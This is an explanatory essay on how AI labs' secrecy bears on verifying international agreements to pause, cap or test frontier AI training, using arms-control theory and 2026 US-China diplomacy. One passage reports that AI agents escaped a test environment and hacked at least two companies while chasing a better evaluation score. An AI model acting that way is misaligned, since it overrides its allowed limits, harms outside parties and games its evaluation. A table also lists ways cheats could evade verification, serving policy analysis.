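# Whether AI lab secrecy helps or hinders verification of international AI agreements

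## What do AI labs keep secret, and what would an agreement need checked?

Verification is how the parties to an international agreement check that the others are keeping it. It is long established in nuclear arms control, where American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's forces directly and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work on behalf of many states. For artificial intelligence (AI), it barely exists. Policymakers began to pay close attention to large-scale AI only around 2023, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Since then, a small number of researchers have asked how states might agree to limit or pause the development of the most capable systems. They worry that such systems could escape human control or make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. A state that held back alone would fall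 behind its rivals and still share the danger from their systems, so each state would want proof that the others were holding back too.

Most of this development happens inside a few companies, known as labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States. Labs keep a lot of information secret, and would be especially reluctant to admit an inspector from a rival country. Their secrecy could prevent verification, help it or make no difference, depending on what is secret and what the agreement covers. A verifier would need only some of the information labs hide, but could not do its job without it.

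### What a frontier lab guards

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one, a lab runs a very large cluster of specialised chips for months. Baker and colleagues use thousands of chips running for several months as their benchmark for large-scale work, and note that by early 2025 frontier projects were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips. Researchers call this computing power compute and measure it in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

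Training a model sets its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training a better model with the same compute. These are harder to protect than the weights, which take up an enormous file, because an engineer may be able to remember a method and take it to her next job. Training data is also bulky, and some of it comes from users, so a leak could harm people outside the lab.

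A computing cluster's location, owner and number of chips are much less sensitive than what the chips are being used for. A full declaration of use, as Baker and colleagues describe it, would contain weights, data and training code, which have direct economic value and may one day have strategic value. A declaration of ownership would reveal far less to a competitor. Baker and colleagues concede that an enemy could use it as a list of targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk. That comparison is persuasive about location but a little less so about size, since the number of chips a lab has bought gives a fair idea of how ambitious its next model will be.

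Schedules and test results help rivals plan, even though nobody can build a model from them. Competitors who know when a lab's next training run starts, or how well its unreleased model writes software, can tell how far behind they are and how long they have to catch up. Detailed results on dangerous skills are also a security risk, because they show malicious readers which models are worth stealing and what they could be used for.

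Labs hide these things from one another, from criminals and from foreign intelligence services, and to some extent from the public. In past arms control, according to Baker and colleagues, governments cared most about leaks that created serious security risks and less about trade secrets. With AI, the two concerns are hard to separate, because a model's weights are a company's main product and its government may also see them as a national asset. A lab and its government may therefore both object to an inspection, for different reasons.

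Much argument about openness in AI runs together three properties that are better kept apart:

- *Secrecy* limits who knows something.
- *Security* limits who can steal it.
- *Integrity* means that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

A lab can have secrecy, security or integrity without the other two. It may tell no one about a method yet store it on a server that any competent intruder could enter, which is secrecy with poor security. It may also publish its weights and still care about integrity, so that users can be sure they have the genuine file. In an inspection, the lab wants secrecy, while the verifier most needs integrity, that is, confidence that nobody has doctored the records, chips and software on which its conclusion rests. The verifier has no general need to end the lab's secrecy. Both sides depend on security. RAND, an American research institute, grades lab security on a scale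 whose top level aims to keep out even the most capable states.

### Three agreements, from least to most intrusive

Suppose first that states agree to a pause, during which nobody trains a model above a certain size. This requires the least from the inspected party, because the verifier only has to confirm that no large training runs are happening. In a strict pause, the big clusters stand idle, which verifiers can detect from their low electricity use. A looser pause would let labs keep serving customers with existing models. The chips would then be busy all day, and the verifier would have to distinguish serving from training, which is much harder.

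A cap on training compute lets training continue as long as no model takes more than an agreed number of FLOP. The verifier now has to know how much training took place, and has to watch for a lab that splits one large run into several small ones. The arithmetic shows which secrets come into play. A common rule of thumb, for a model that uses all its weights all the time, puts training compute at

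training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Labs often keep both of those numbers to themselves. But one can also come at the total from the hardware:

available FLOP = chips × speed of each chip × share of capacity in use × time.

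Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity, perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days. They would need most of a year to train the model in the example. A verifier who knows only what hardware a lab has can therefore calculate the most computing it could have done. If that maximum is below the cap, the verifier can stop there. If it is above the cap, as it will be for any lab with enough chips to serve many customers, the verifier has to find out what the rest of the computing was used for.

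The third kind of agreement obliges labs to declare their large training runs or to submit their models to agreed tests. Baker and colleagues give the example of a test that measures how far a model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the result points to an unmanageable risk, the lab must reduce it, and confirm the reduction with further tests, before deploying the model at scale. Declaring that a run exists reveals little, but testing gives the verifier deeper access to the model than a pause or a cap would. This kind of agreement therefore restricts labs least but may expose them most, and a lab that fears for its secrets could reasonably prefer a pause or a cap.

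Any of these rules may also fail to achieve its purpose even if everyone obeys it. As Baker and colleagues say, proving that a lab used fewer than a set number of operations to train a model does not prove that the model is harmless. Chips are becoming faster and more plentiful, and more efficient algorithms produce more capability from the same amount of compute every year. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back a given capability indefinitely, and see its role as monitoring frontier AI while states prepare defences.

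### What the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that shows it is complying, perhaps falsely; the verifier is the party that checks. The prover may be a company or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier may be a government body, as in the American and Soviet inspections, or a third party like the IAEA. Their working paper, which drew on 18 interviews with experts and had not gone through formal peer review, starts from a framework of the IAEA's and breaks the verifier's task into four subgoals:

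1. *Declared work happened as declared.* A lab might report that a cluster spent the spring answering customers' questions when it spent the spring training a new model.
2. *Declared work meets the rules.* A lab can be perfectly honest and still in breach. It may openly deploy a model and hope nobody notices that it lacked an approval, or list training data that contains forbidden biological sequences.
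3. *Known data centres are fully accounted for.* The declared work has to add up to what the chips could have done, with no large block of computing left over.
4. *There are no hidden data centres.* The same goes for a large number of chips scattered over many small sites under one owner's control.

If all four subgoals are met, the prover has not used compute on a large scale to break the agreement. But a prover who means to cheat needs to get past only one of them, and will choose the one where detection is least likely, so the chance of catching him is roughly the lowest of the four. If a regime would expose a false declaration 90 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, it has about a 20 per cent chance of catching a covert project, meaning AI development that one party hides from the others. Spending more on checking declarations would not raise that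 figure. A cheat might also split the work evenly between unexplained hours at a known site and a hidden site, so that neither half looks large. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold for the whole.

Baker and colleagues build the scheme around AI chips because large collections of them are easier to find than algorithms and data, and have fewer uses than electricity. Algorithms and data take up so little room that nobody could account for every copy, and electricity has too many innocent uses. But a scheme based on large collections of chips misses small-scale work, which may include running a dangerous frontier model on a modest number of chips. Baker and colleagues admit that it is not clear such a model has to run at scale to do harm.

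Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for gathering the evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four subgoals alone if it were fully built, but none has been. The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect provers to be able to get round the technical ones until research has made substantial progress.

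The subgoals help identify which secrets a verifier has to learn. Checks on declared work involve weights, methods and data, but the search for hidden data centres does not. Even where a check involves a secret, the verifier may not need to see it. Baker and colleagues envisage computers whose security both sides can confirm, such as a protected area of a chip that the operator cannot read. These would process a lot of information but give the verifier only a verdict. In the table below, "yes or no" means an arrangement of this kind. The entries are inferences from the framework, not findings of Baker and colleagues.

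| What the lab guards | Pause on large training runs | Cap on training compute | Duty to declare runs or test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Not needed if chips stand idle; yes or no if they still serve users | Yes or no: did this training produce this model? | Yes or no: does the model pass? |
| Algorithmic secrets | Not needed | Yes or no: does the code match the declared FLOP? | Yes or no: does the code match the declaration? |
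| Training data | Not needed | Yes or no: does the amount match the declared FLOP? | Yes or no: does it contain anything forbidden? |
| Size and location of clusters | Needed | Needed | Needed, if labs must declare every large run |
| Use of clusters | Yes or no: is any of it a large training run? | Yes or no: does every model stay under the cap? | Needed in outline: that a run took place, and its size |
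| Schedules | Not needed | Not needed | Needed only if labs must give notice before a run |
| Test results | Not needed | Not needed | Yes or no, unless the parties agree to share scores |

A pause and a cap share only one requirement, that the verifier know the size and location of clusters, which is among the less sensitive information a lab has. A narrower rule may not require even this. If the parties want only to confirm that one model passed its tests, nobody has to search for hidden data centres, though such a rule would do nothing about a covert project.

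For weights, methods and data, the most common entry is "yes or no". Such an answer works only if the lab believes that nothing else gets out and the verifier believes the answer. Otherwise, secrecy and inspection are in direct conflict. A single pass or fail reveals very little, but a verifier who can choose thousands of questions could piece together more than the lab meant to disclose. Baker and colleagues propose that the approved program restrict the questions, so that a tester could run the model but not read its individual weights. The verifier could also show the lab the tests in advance, but that would make it easier for the lab to prepare a model that passes them and breaks the rules elsewhere.

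### Where things stand in December 2026

The labs' own employees have asked for such tools. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies while trying to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The prisoner's dilemma in the headline is that a lab that slows down alone mainly helps its competitors.

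A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to work with other countries on the technical means and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. Fortune (2026) contrasted the letter with the long-held belief that a pause would give China the advantage, and reported that some experts favour a deal similar to nuclear arms control, with verification and restraint on both sides.

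The letter is good evidence that many of the people who hold the secrets want a verifiable slowdown to be possible, but weaker evidence of what they would let an inspector see. A lab can help develop a monitoring tool without revealing much, but it gives up more of its secrecy once the tool is running in its own data centre.

Governments have moved more slowly. The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of that month, after Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' texts. The next exchange is due "by November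 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The American version also uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would cover testing without requiring either country to do it. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Both reports predate that round, so neither includes its outcome.

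Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the guardrails would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent described another understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's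 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

None of these announcements requires either country to pause training, cap it or declare a run, so a verifier has nothing to check. The rivalry over hardware has also intensified. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent, and that Bessent said American labs needed to keep their technological lead.

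VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. Lab secrecy complicates even the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

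## Why can secrecy stop rivals from agreeing to be inspected?

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to hold back, but they seldom do. Each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can dispel that fear by letting in the other side's inspectors, but the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think states refuse because of what else the inspectors would see. Someone with enough access to a military base to confirm that it holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and later writers on AI verification have adopted the idea.

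### How the model works

The model has two players: A, who watches, and B, who may arm. They bargain over some disputed good worth 1 in each period, and both discount the future by a factor δ. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers him a share of the good. The costly action could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of her own.
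2. B opens or closes himself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. If he rejects it, the game ends in conflict.
3. If he accepts, B decides whether to invest in arms. This costs him k and succeeds with probability λ.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it at once. If it fails, A still has a chance τ of detecting the attempt, and τ is higher when B is open.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A may arm or attack in response. In a deal, A gives B a larger share for as long as she detects no arming. With the paper's subscripts stripped out, B will keep his side only if

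δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. It equals the chance that arming works times the difference between what B can get once armed (W) and what he gets if A punishes him (P), minus the cost of arming. On the left-hand side, S is the most A can offer B for complying, which is the total value of peace minus what the two sides would get if the deal collapsed. B loses S if his arming succeeds, because success is public, or if it fails and A detects the attempt.

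If A's spies and satellites make τ high enough by themselves, the deal needs no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal. Otherwise B has to open up, and a second condition comes in:

1 + δE − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

E is the value of conflict to A if she attacks B while he is open to her inspectors. V is what B can expect if he shuts the inspectors out, fails to arm and returns to having no deal. The right-hand side is the total value of the good over all periods. A deal must give each side at least as much as it could get by leaving, and both amounts must come out of that total. The more A learns from her inspections, the larger E becomes, until the total can no longer cover both E and V.

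The first condition therefore sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the second sets a maximum. Above the maximum, A would rather exploit what she has learned than keep the deal. B can foresee this and will not allow that much monitoring. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring satisfies both conditions.

If inspection reveals only whether B is complying, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Suppose B could arm very quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B had started, so she would be no worse off than if they had never made a deal, and until then both would have saved the cost of arming. A large prize for cheating therefore prevents a deal only when inspection also reveals other information about B. This result assumes that A can offer B a large enough share to make restraint worthwhile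 for him, which is doubtful if the prize is lasting dominance.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the two conditions can collide. Suppose a government gains 10 from a breach that nobody detects and loses 40 from one that the verifier detects. If p is the chance of detection, cheating pays when

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 40,

which is true for any p below 20 per cent. The verifier therefore needs a detection rate above 20 per cent. Suppose also that she would detect nothing without inspectors, that each day of inspection adds 2 percentage points of detection and 1 unit of disclosure, and that the owner of the site tolerates 8 units of disclosure. Ten days would bring detection to exactly 20 per cent, so the verifier needs eleven. The owner will accept eight at most, which gives only 16 per cent. No deal exists.

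If the owner halves the disclosure per day, perhaps by covering equipment that has no bearing on the agreement, he loses 5.5 units over eleven days and could accept up to sixteen days. Any number of days from eleven to sixteen would then satisfy both sides.

Better spying from outside could also make a deal possible. If satellites and informants gave the verifier a 5 per cent chance of detecting cheating before the inspection began, eight days on site would raise it to 21 per cent at the original rate of disclosure. A harsher penalty could do the same. If the penalty rose to 60, the threshold would fall to about 14 per cent, and eight days would be enough. But if the gain from cheating doubled to 20, with the penalty back at 40, the threshold would rise to 33 per cent. The verifier would then need seventeen days, and even at half a unit a day the owner would disclose 8.5 units, slightly more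 than the owner will accept.

With the original payoffs and no outside help, the verifier needs 20 points of detection and the owner will tolerate 8 units of disclosure, so each unit must yield more than 2.5 points. Each unit yields 2 points at first and 4 after the halving. The example takes the owner's tolerance as given, whereas Coe and Vaynman derive it from the verifier's temptation to exploit what she learns.

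### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. The first is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, when United Nations inspectors were trying to confirm that the country had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, and on captured tapes Saddam Hussein's officials discuss whether the latest request would endanger the regime. They had reason to worry, because the United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Much of what the inspectors wanted to see would also have helped an assassin, since Saddam lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the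 office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened. Good evidence supports the first claim, but the second is harder to accept because the US government was already trying to topple Saddam and may have had other reasons to invade.

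Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Air and land forces were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them because it wanted to hide its military weakness. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a dangerously low level, which was acceptable only if other countries did not find out. If France found out, it would have reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A lab that has fallen behind its rivals might have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

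The strongest evidence comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the same two states negotiated over the same weapons twice and agreed on inspections only the second time. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. In the second round, from 1985, American negotiators asked for access to only one missile factory. They had also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the other missiles. Both sides accepted that some violations might escape notice. The sensor alone might not have been enough, but the Soviet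 leadership had also changed its mind about the risk of inspection, having concluded that the army objected more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

### Silos, fermenters and AI clusters

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When they are hard to tell apart, a verifier needs closer access. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. When it is widely used, an inspector who comes to look at one thing will see many others. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapon technologies and found the worst record where low distinguishability and high integration occur together, a combination they call the "dead zone".

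Limits on a technology can become easier to verify over time, as happened with long-range missiles. In 1964, the superpowers discussed a freeze on them. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the military missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could now tell them apart from above, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced limits on missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe say the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart, whatever the quality of the cameras.

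Biotechnology has both problems. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may sit in a plant full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. Daley adds that negotiations over one also failed because of ordinary politics, including disputes about trade secrets, biodefence and export controls.

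The table below uses Vaynman and Volpe's judgements except in the last row, which is an inference from their definitions.

| Technology | Easy to tell permitted from forbidden use? | Breadth of use | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from about 1970 | Yes | Narrow | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Nuclear fuel plants | No | Narrow | Intrusive inspections by the IAEA |
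| Warships between the wars | Yes | Wide | Tonnage limits without inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Wide | A ban without an inspection system |
| AI clusters | The building, yes; the work inside it, no | Wide | No limits so far |

An AI cluster is hard to hide, like a missile silo, because it is large, stays in one place and draws a great deal of power. Its use is harder to establish, as with a fermenter, because the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Daley places it uneasily between the two, because a single cluster may support permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

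Vaynman and Volpe's data cannot show how an AI agreement would fare, because the data cover only weapons and the platforms that carry them, not components such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the technologies they excluded would have fallen in the dead zone, but that states had little to gain from limiting them anyway. The absence of past agreements on computer chips is therefore weak evidence about frontier AI, where the reasons for restraint are stronger.

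### Three inspections or seven

The model does not specify who decides how much monitoring is enough, a question raised by a test-ban dispute in the early 1960s. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the obstacle. Instruments could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, so the West wanted to send inspectors to doubtful sites.

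According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960 after the United States suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean recalled that the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Kuznetsov, had asked him in October 1962 whether the United States could accept two or three. In February 1963, the United States lowered its request to seven. The Soviet Union refused again but indicated that two or three might be possible. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written that March, pointed out that the Americans had tacitly admitted they no longer thought a treaty needed many inspections, and the Soviets that they no longer thought three would hurt them.

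The gap never closed, and on 15 July 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would permit no inspections. They answered that, as a first step, their governments would accept a ban without inspection in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The three governments signed that treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the treaty covered only the part of the ban that suited a closed deal, leaving out the part that needed an open one.

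Daley calls both figures, three and seven, political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. No scientist had worked out that either was the right number. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. As he presents it, she argues that instruments and evasion techniques narrow the range of sensible answers, but politicians choose within it. The Kennedy administration could not agree on a figure even internally, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Opponents of a ban also made much of cavity decoupling, a real technique in which a cheat muffles a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. They assumed that the geology and construction would go well for the cheat, and treated any remaining chance of success as a reason to have no treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult the technique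 would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

Coe and Vaynman think that accounts like Gallagher's put too much weight on domestic politics. They think hawks have something to complain about only because the trade-off is severe and the other side will not allow enough monitoring to satisfy them. The test ban fits neither explanation perfectly. It is hard to see what military secret a seventh visit would have exposed that the first three would not, which favours Gallagher. But the sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. Kuznetsov was asking about "invitational" ones, and three visits at the host's invitation would have revealed much less than seven at places the visitor chose.

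An AI agreement would leave similar room for argument. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared training run the verifier must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. Daley expects that some objections will concern real defects, while others will be attempts to kill the agreement disguised as engineering requirements.

### Does better monitoring make agreement easier?

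Better detection helps in the worked example, but Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that it may not help with AI. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare any training run above a certain size in advance. Neither would have to stop, and each would only get warning of what the other was doing. He thinks both might want this as long as neither expects a small lead to become permanent. To check the declarations, a verifier would collect records of chip numbers, network traffic and use.

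The software that finds a forbidden run in those records can also extract other information. A series of summary reports may show how often a lab runs experiments, and patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A verifier who combines the records with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers may be able to predict when the next model is due. The verifier can also keep the records and analyse them again in five years with better tools, so the inspected state also has to worry about what future software will extract.

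Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences hands over less data. The other side is then less certain that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement on that side use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the original fear worse.

How bad this is depends on whether detection or disclosure grows faster. If better analysis raises detection in the invented example from 2 points a day to 3, the verifier needs only seven days. If disclosure also rises from 1 unit a day to 1.5, the owner reveals 10.5 units in that time, which is more than the 8 it will tolerate, so there is still no deal. If disclosure rises only to 1.1, the total is 7.7 and the two sides can agree. Daley is right that a stronger monitor can narrow the room for agreement, but the loop is not inevitable.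 The worry about stored data is more damaging, because it lowers the owner's tolerance. If that fell from 8 units to 5, even the deal that became possible when disclosure was halved would fail, since eleven days at half a unit a day would reveal 5.5 units.

Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The system must separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what does not concern them, and the inspected side must be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. A chip that signs a report of what it ran is one possible way to do this. Daley wants designers to state which attacker they are defending against, test how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone keeps the records. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in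 six small verification tasks, but says nobody has yet shown filterability for a whole verification regime facing a hostile state.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could verify rules on computing in data centres after a few years of serious effort, though not today. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for instance that labs can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. They accept Coe and Vaynman's trade-off but deny that its severity is fixed. A method that proved compliance and revealed nothing else would avoid the trade-off altogether, and modern cryptography comes much closer to that than anything Cold War negotiators had. Harack and colleagues criticise Vaynman and Volpe for judging AI verification politically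 infeasible without considering such methods.

They also have few concerns about human inspectors. Someone walking through a data centre would see the building's layout, the equipment and how it is connected, which is roughly what the inspector came to check. That exposes less than letting Soviet officers into a missile factory, and Harack and colleagues advise states to reduce the exposure further by keeping AI clusters away from military hardware. Inspectors could check a data centre when it joined the scheme and return for spot checks, but with millions of AI chips in the world, they could not keep examining every one.

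This answers part of Daley's argument, but he worries more about what an analyst can infer from years of records than about what a visitor sees in an afternoon. Harack and colleagues observe that an inspection does no harm if a rival's spies already know everything it might accidentally reveal. Daley's reasoning implies that what spies already know can make an innocent record more revealing, because it helps them interpret the record. Both can be true, since inspection is harmless when the rival knows everything but may do the most damage when the rival knows almost everything. Frontier labs are probably in the second position, since outsiders can learn a good deal about their buildings and chips but much less about their methods. The hopeful view therefore holds only if the inspection system's outputs are few and fixed in advance, and Harack and colleagues say that no approach will be perfect.

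### When the secret belongs to a company

Coe and Vaynman wrote about military secrets, and a lab's secrets are largely commercial, but their model carries over easily in one respect. A's costly action can be an arms build-up of her own, which here would mean training a rival AI model. If her inspectors have learned a better training method, she can train that model faster and with fewer chips, so E rises just as it would if they had found a weak point in an air defence.

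In other respects, the model fits poorly. It assumes that what A learns hurts B only if the deal breaks down, but a leaked trade secret loses value even while everyone is complying, because a competitor can use it at once to make a better product. In a footnote on the expense of monitoring, Coe and Vaynman come closest to this case, granting that a high enough cost could make a deal not worth having even without any danger to security. Business lost through leaked trade secrets would be a cost of this kind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 5 to the inspected country and each day of inspection costs its labs 0.5 in lost business. Eleven days would cost 5.5, so the country would do better to refuse, even if its armed forces had no objection.

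B is also now two players, a government that signs the agreement and enjoys its benefits, and a company that gives up the secret. The company may fear a domestic competitor as much as a foreign one, and a method that leaks through a foreign inspectorate could reach both. Harack and colleagues mostly set corporate secrets aside, arguing that whatever reassures armies and intelligence agencies will usually be good enough for companies. That is plausible for the technology but less so for the politics, because an army answers to the government that made the deal, while a company can lobby against it.

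The rule that successful arming becomes public at once also fits AI labs poorly. Coe and Vaynman justify it by saying that a newly armed state will want to show its strength in order to bargain. But a lab that has secretly trained a powerful model might prefer to keep it in-house to speed up its own research. Success would then no longer reveal the cheating, so the verifier would have to rely on τ alone, and the minimum level of monitoring would rise.

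Concern for trade secrets has helped to prevent inspections in some cases but not others. It helped to prevent them under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but West Germany later accepted nuclear inspections, partly because they would show Moscow that it was not building a bomb. Chemical weapons may be the nearest parallel to AI, since the technology had little military use but was widespread in civilian industry. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets, and states still concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

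A government could also compensate a lab for commercial losses, such as sales lost because a method leaked. Money would help much less with the military losses if a rival's armed forces could use the same method.

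## What can be checked from outside a lab?

A closed deal, in Coe and Vaynman's sense, would let labs keep inspectors out. Whether such a deal is possible for AI depends on how much of a compute limit outsiders can check, regardless of what a lab conceals.

In arms control, "national technical means" are a state's own ways of observing a rival without its help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts five of its ten methods for detecting illegal training runs and data centres in this category. The survey is early and, by its own account, not systematic, but it pairs each method with a way to defeat it.

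| Method | Whose consent it needs | How a cheat might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing (satellites, aircraft) | Nobody's | Build underground; pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Nobody's | Mask the load; build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Nobody's | Make chips at home; use older chips |
| Financial intelligence | Nobody's | Buy through shell companies |
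| Whistleblowers | Nobody's | Tighten secrecy; employ few people |
| Data centre inspections | The host state's | Hide hardware; doctor the logs |
| Chip factory inspections | The host state's | Hide a production line |
| AI developer inspections | The host state's | Hide code; use an organisation not registered as a developer |
| Chip location tracking | Chip-making states' | Modify the chip; fake its location |
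| Chip-based reporting | Chip-making states' | Modify the chip's built-in software; spread the training out |

Some checks from outside a lab are harder to make without cooperation than others. A state can photograph a rival's territory from orbit without permission, but it can get the rival's electricity records only from the utilities or by espionage.

### Estimating a data centre's size from its fans

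A modern AI data centre produces so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish the building from a warehouse, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how this research organisation maps the industry from public sources. Its analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and convert the result into chips:

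power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, the analysts infer it from what the owner was buying at the time. They then express the total in H100s, an Nvidia chip that is the field's standard unit.

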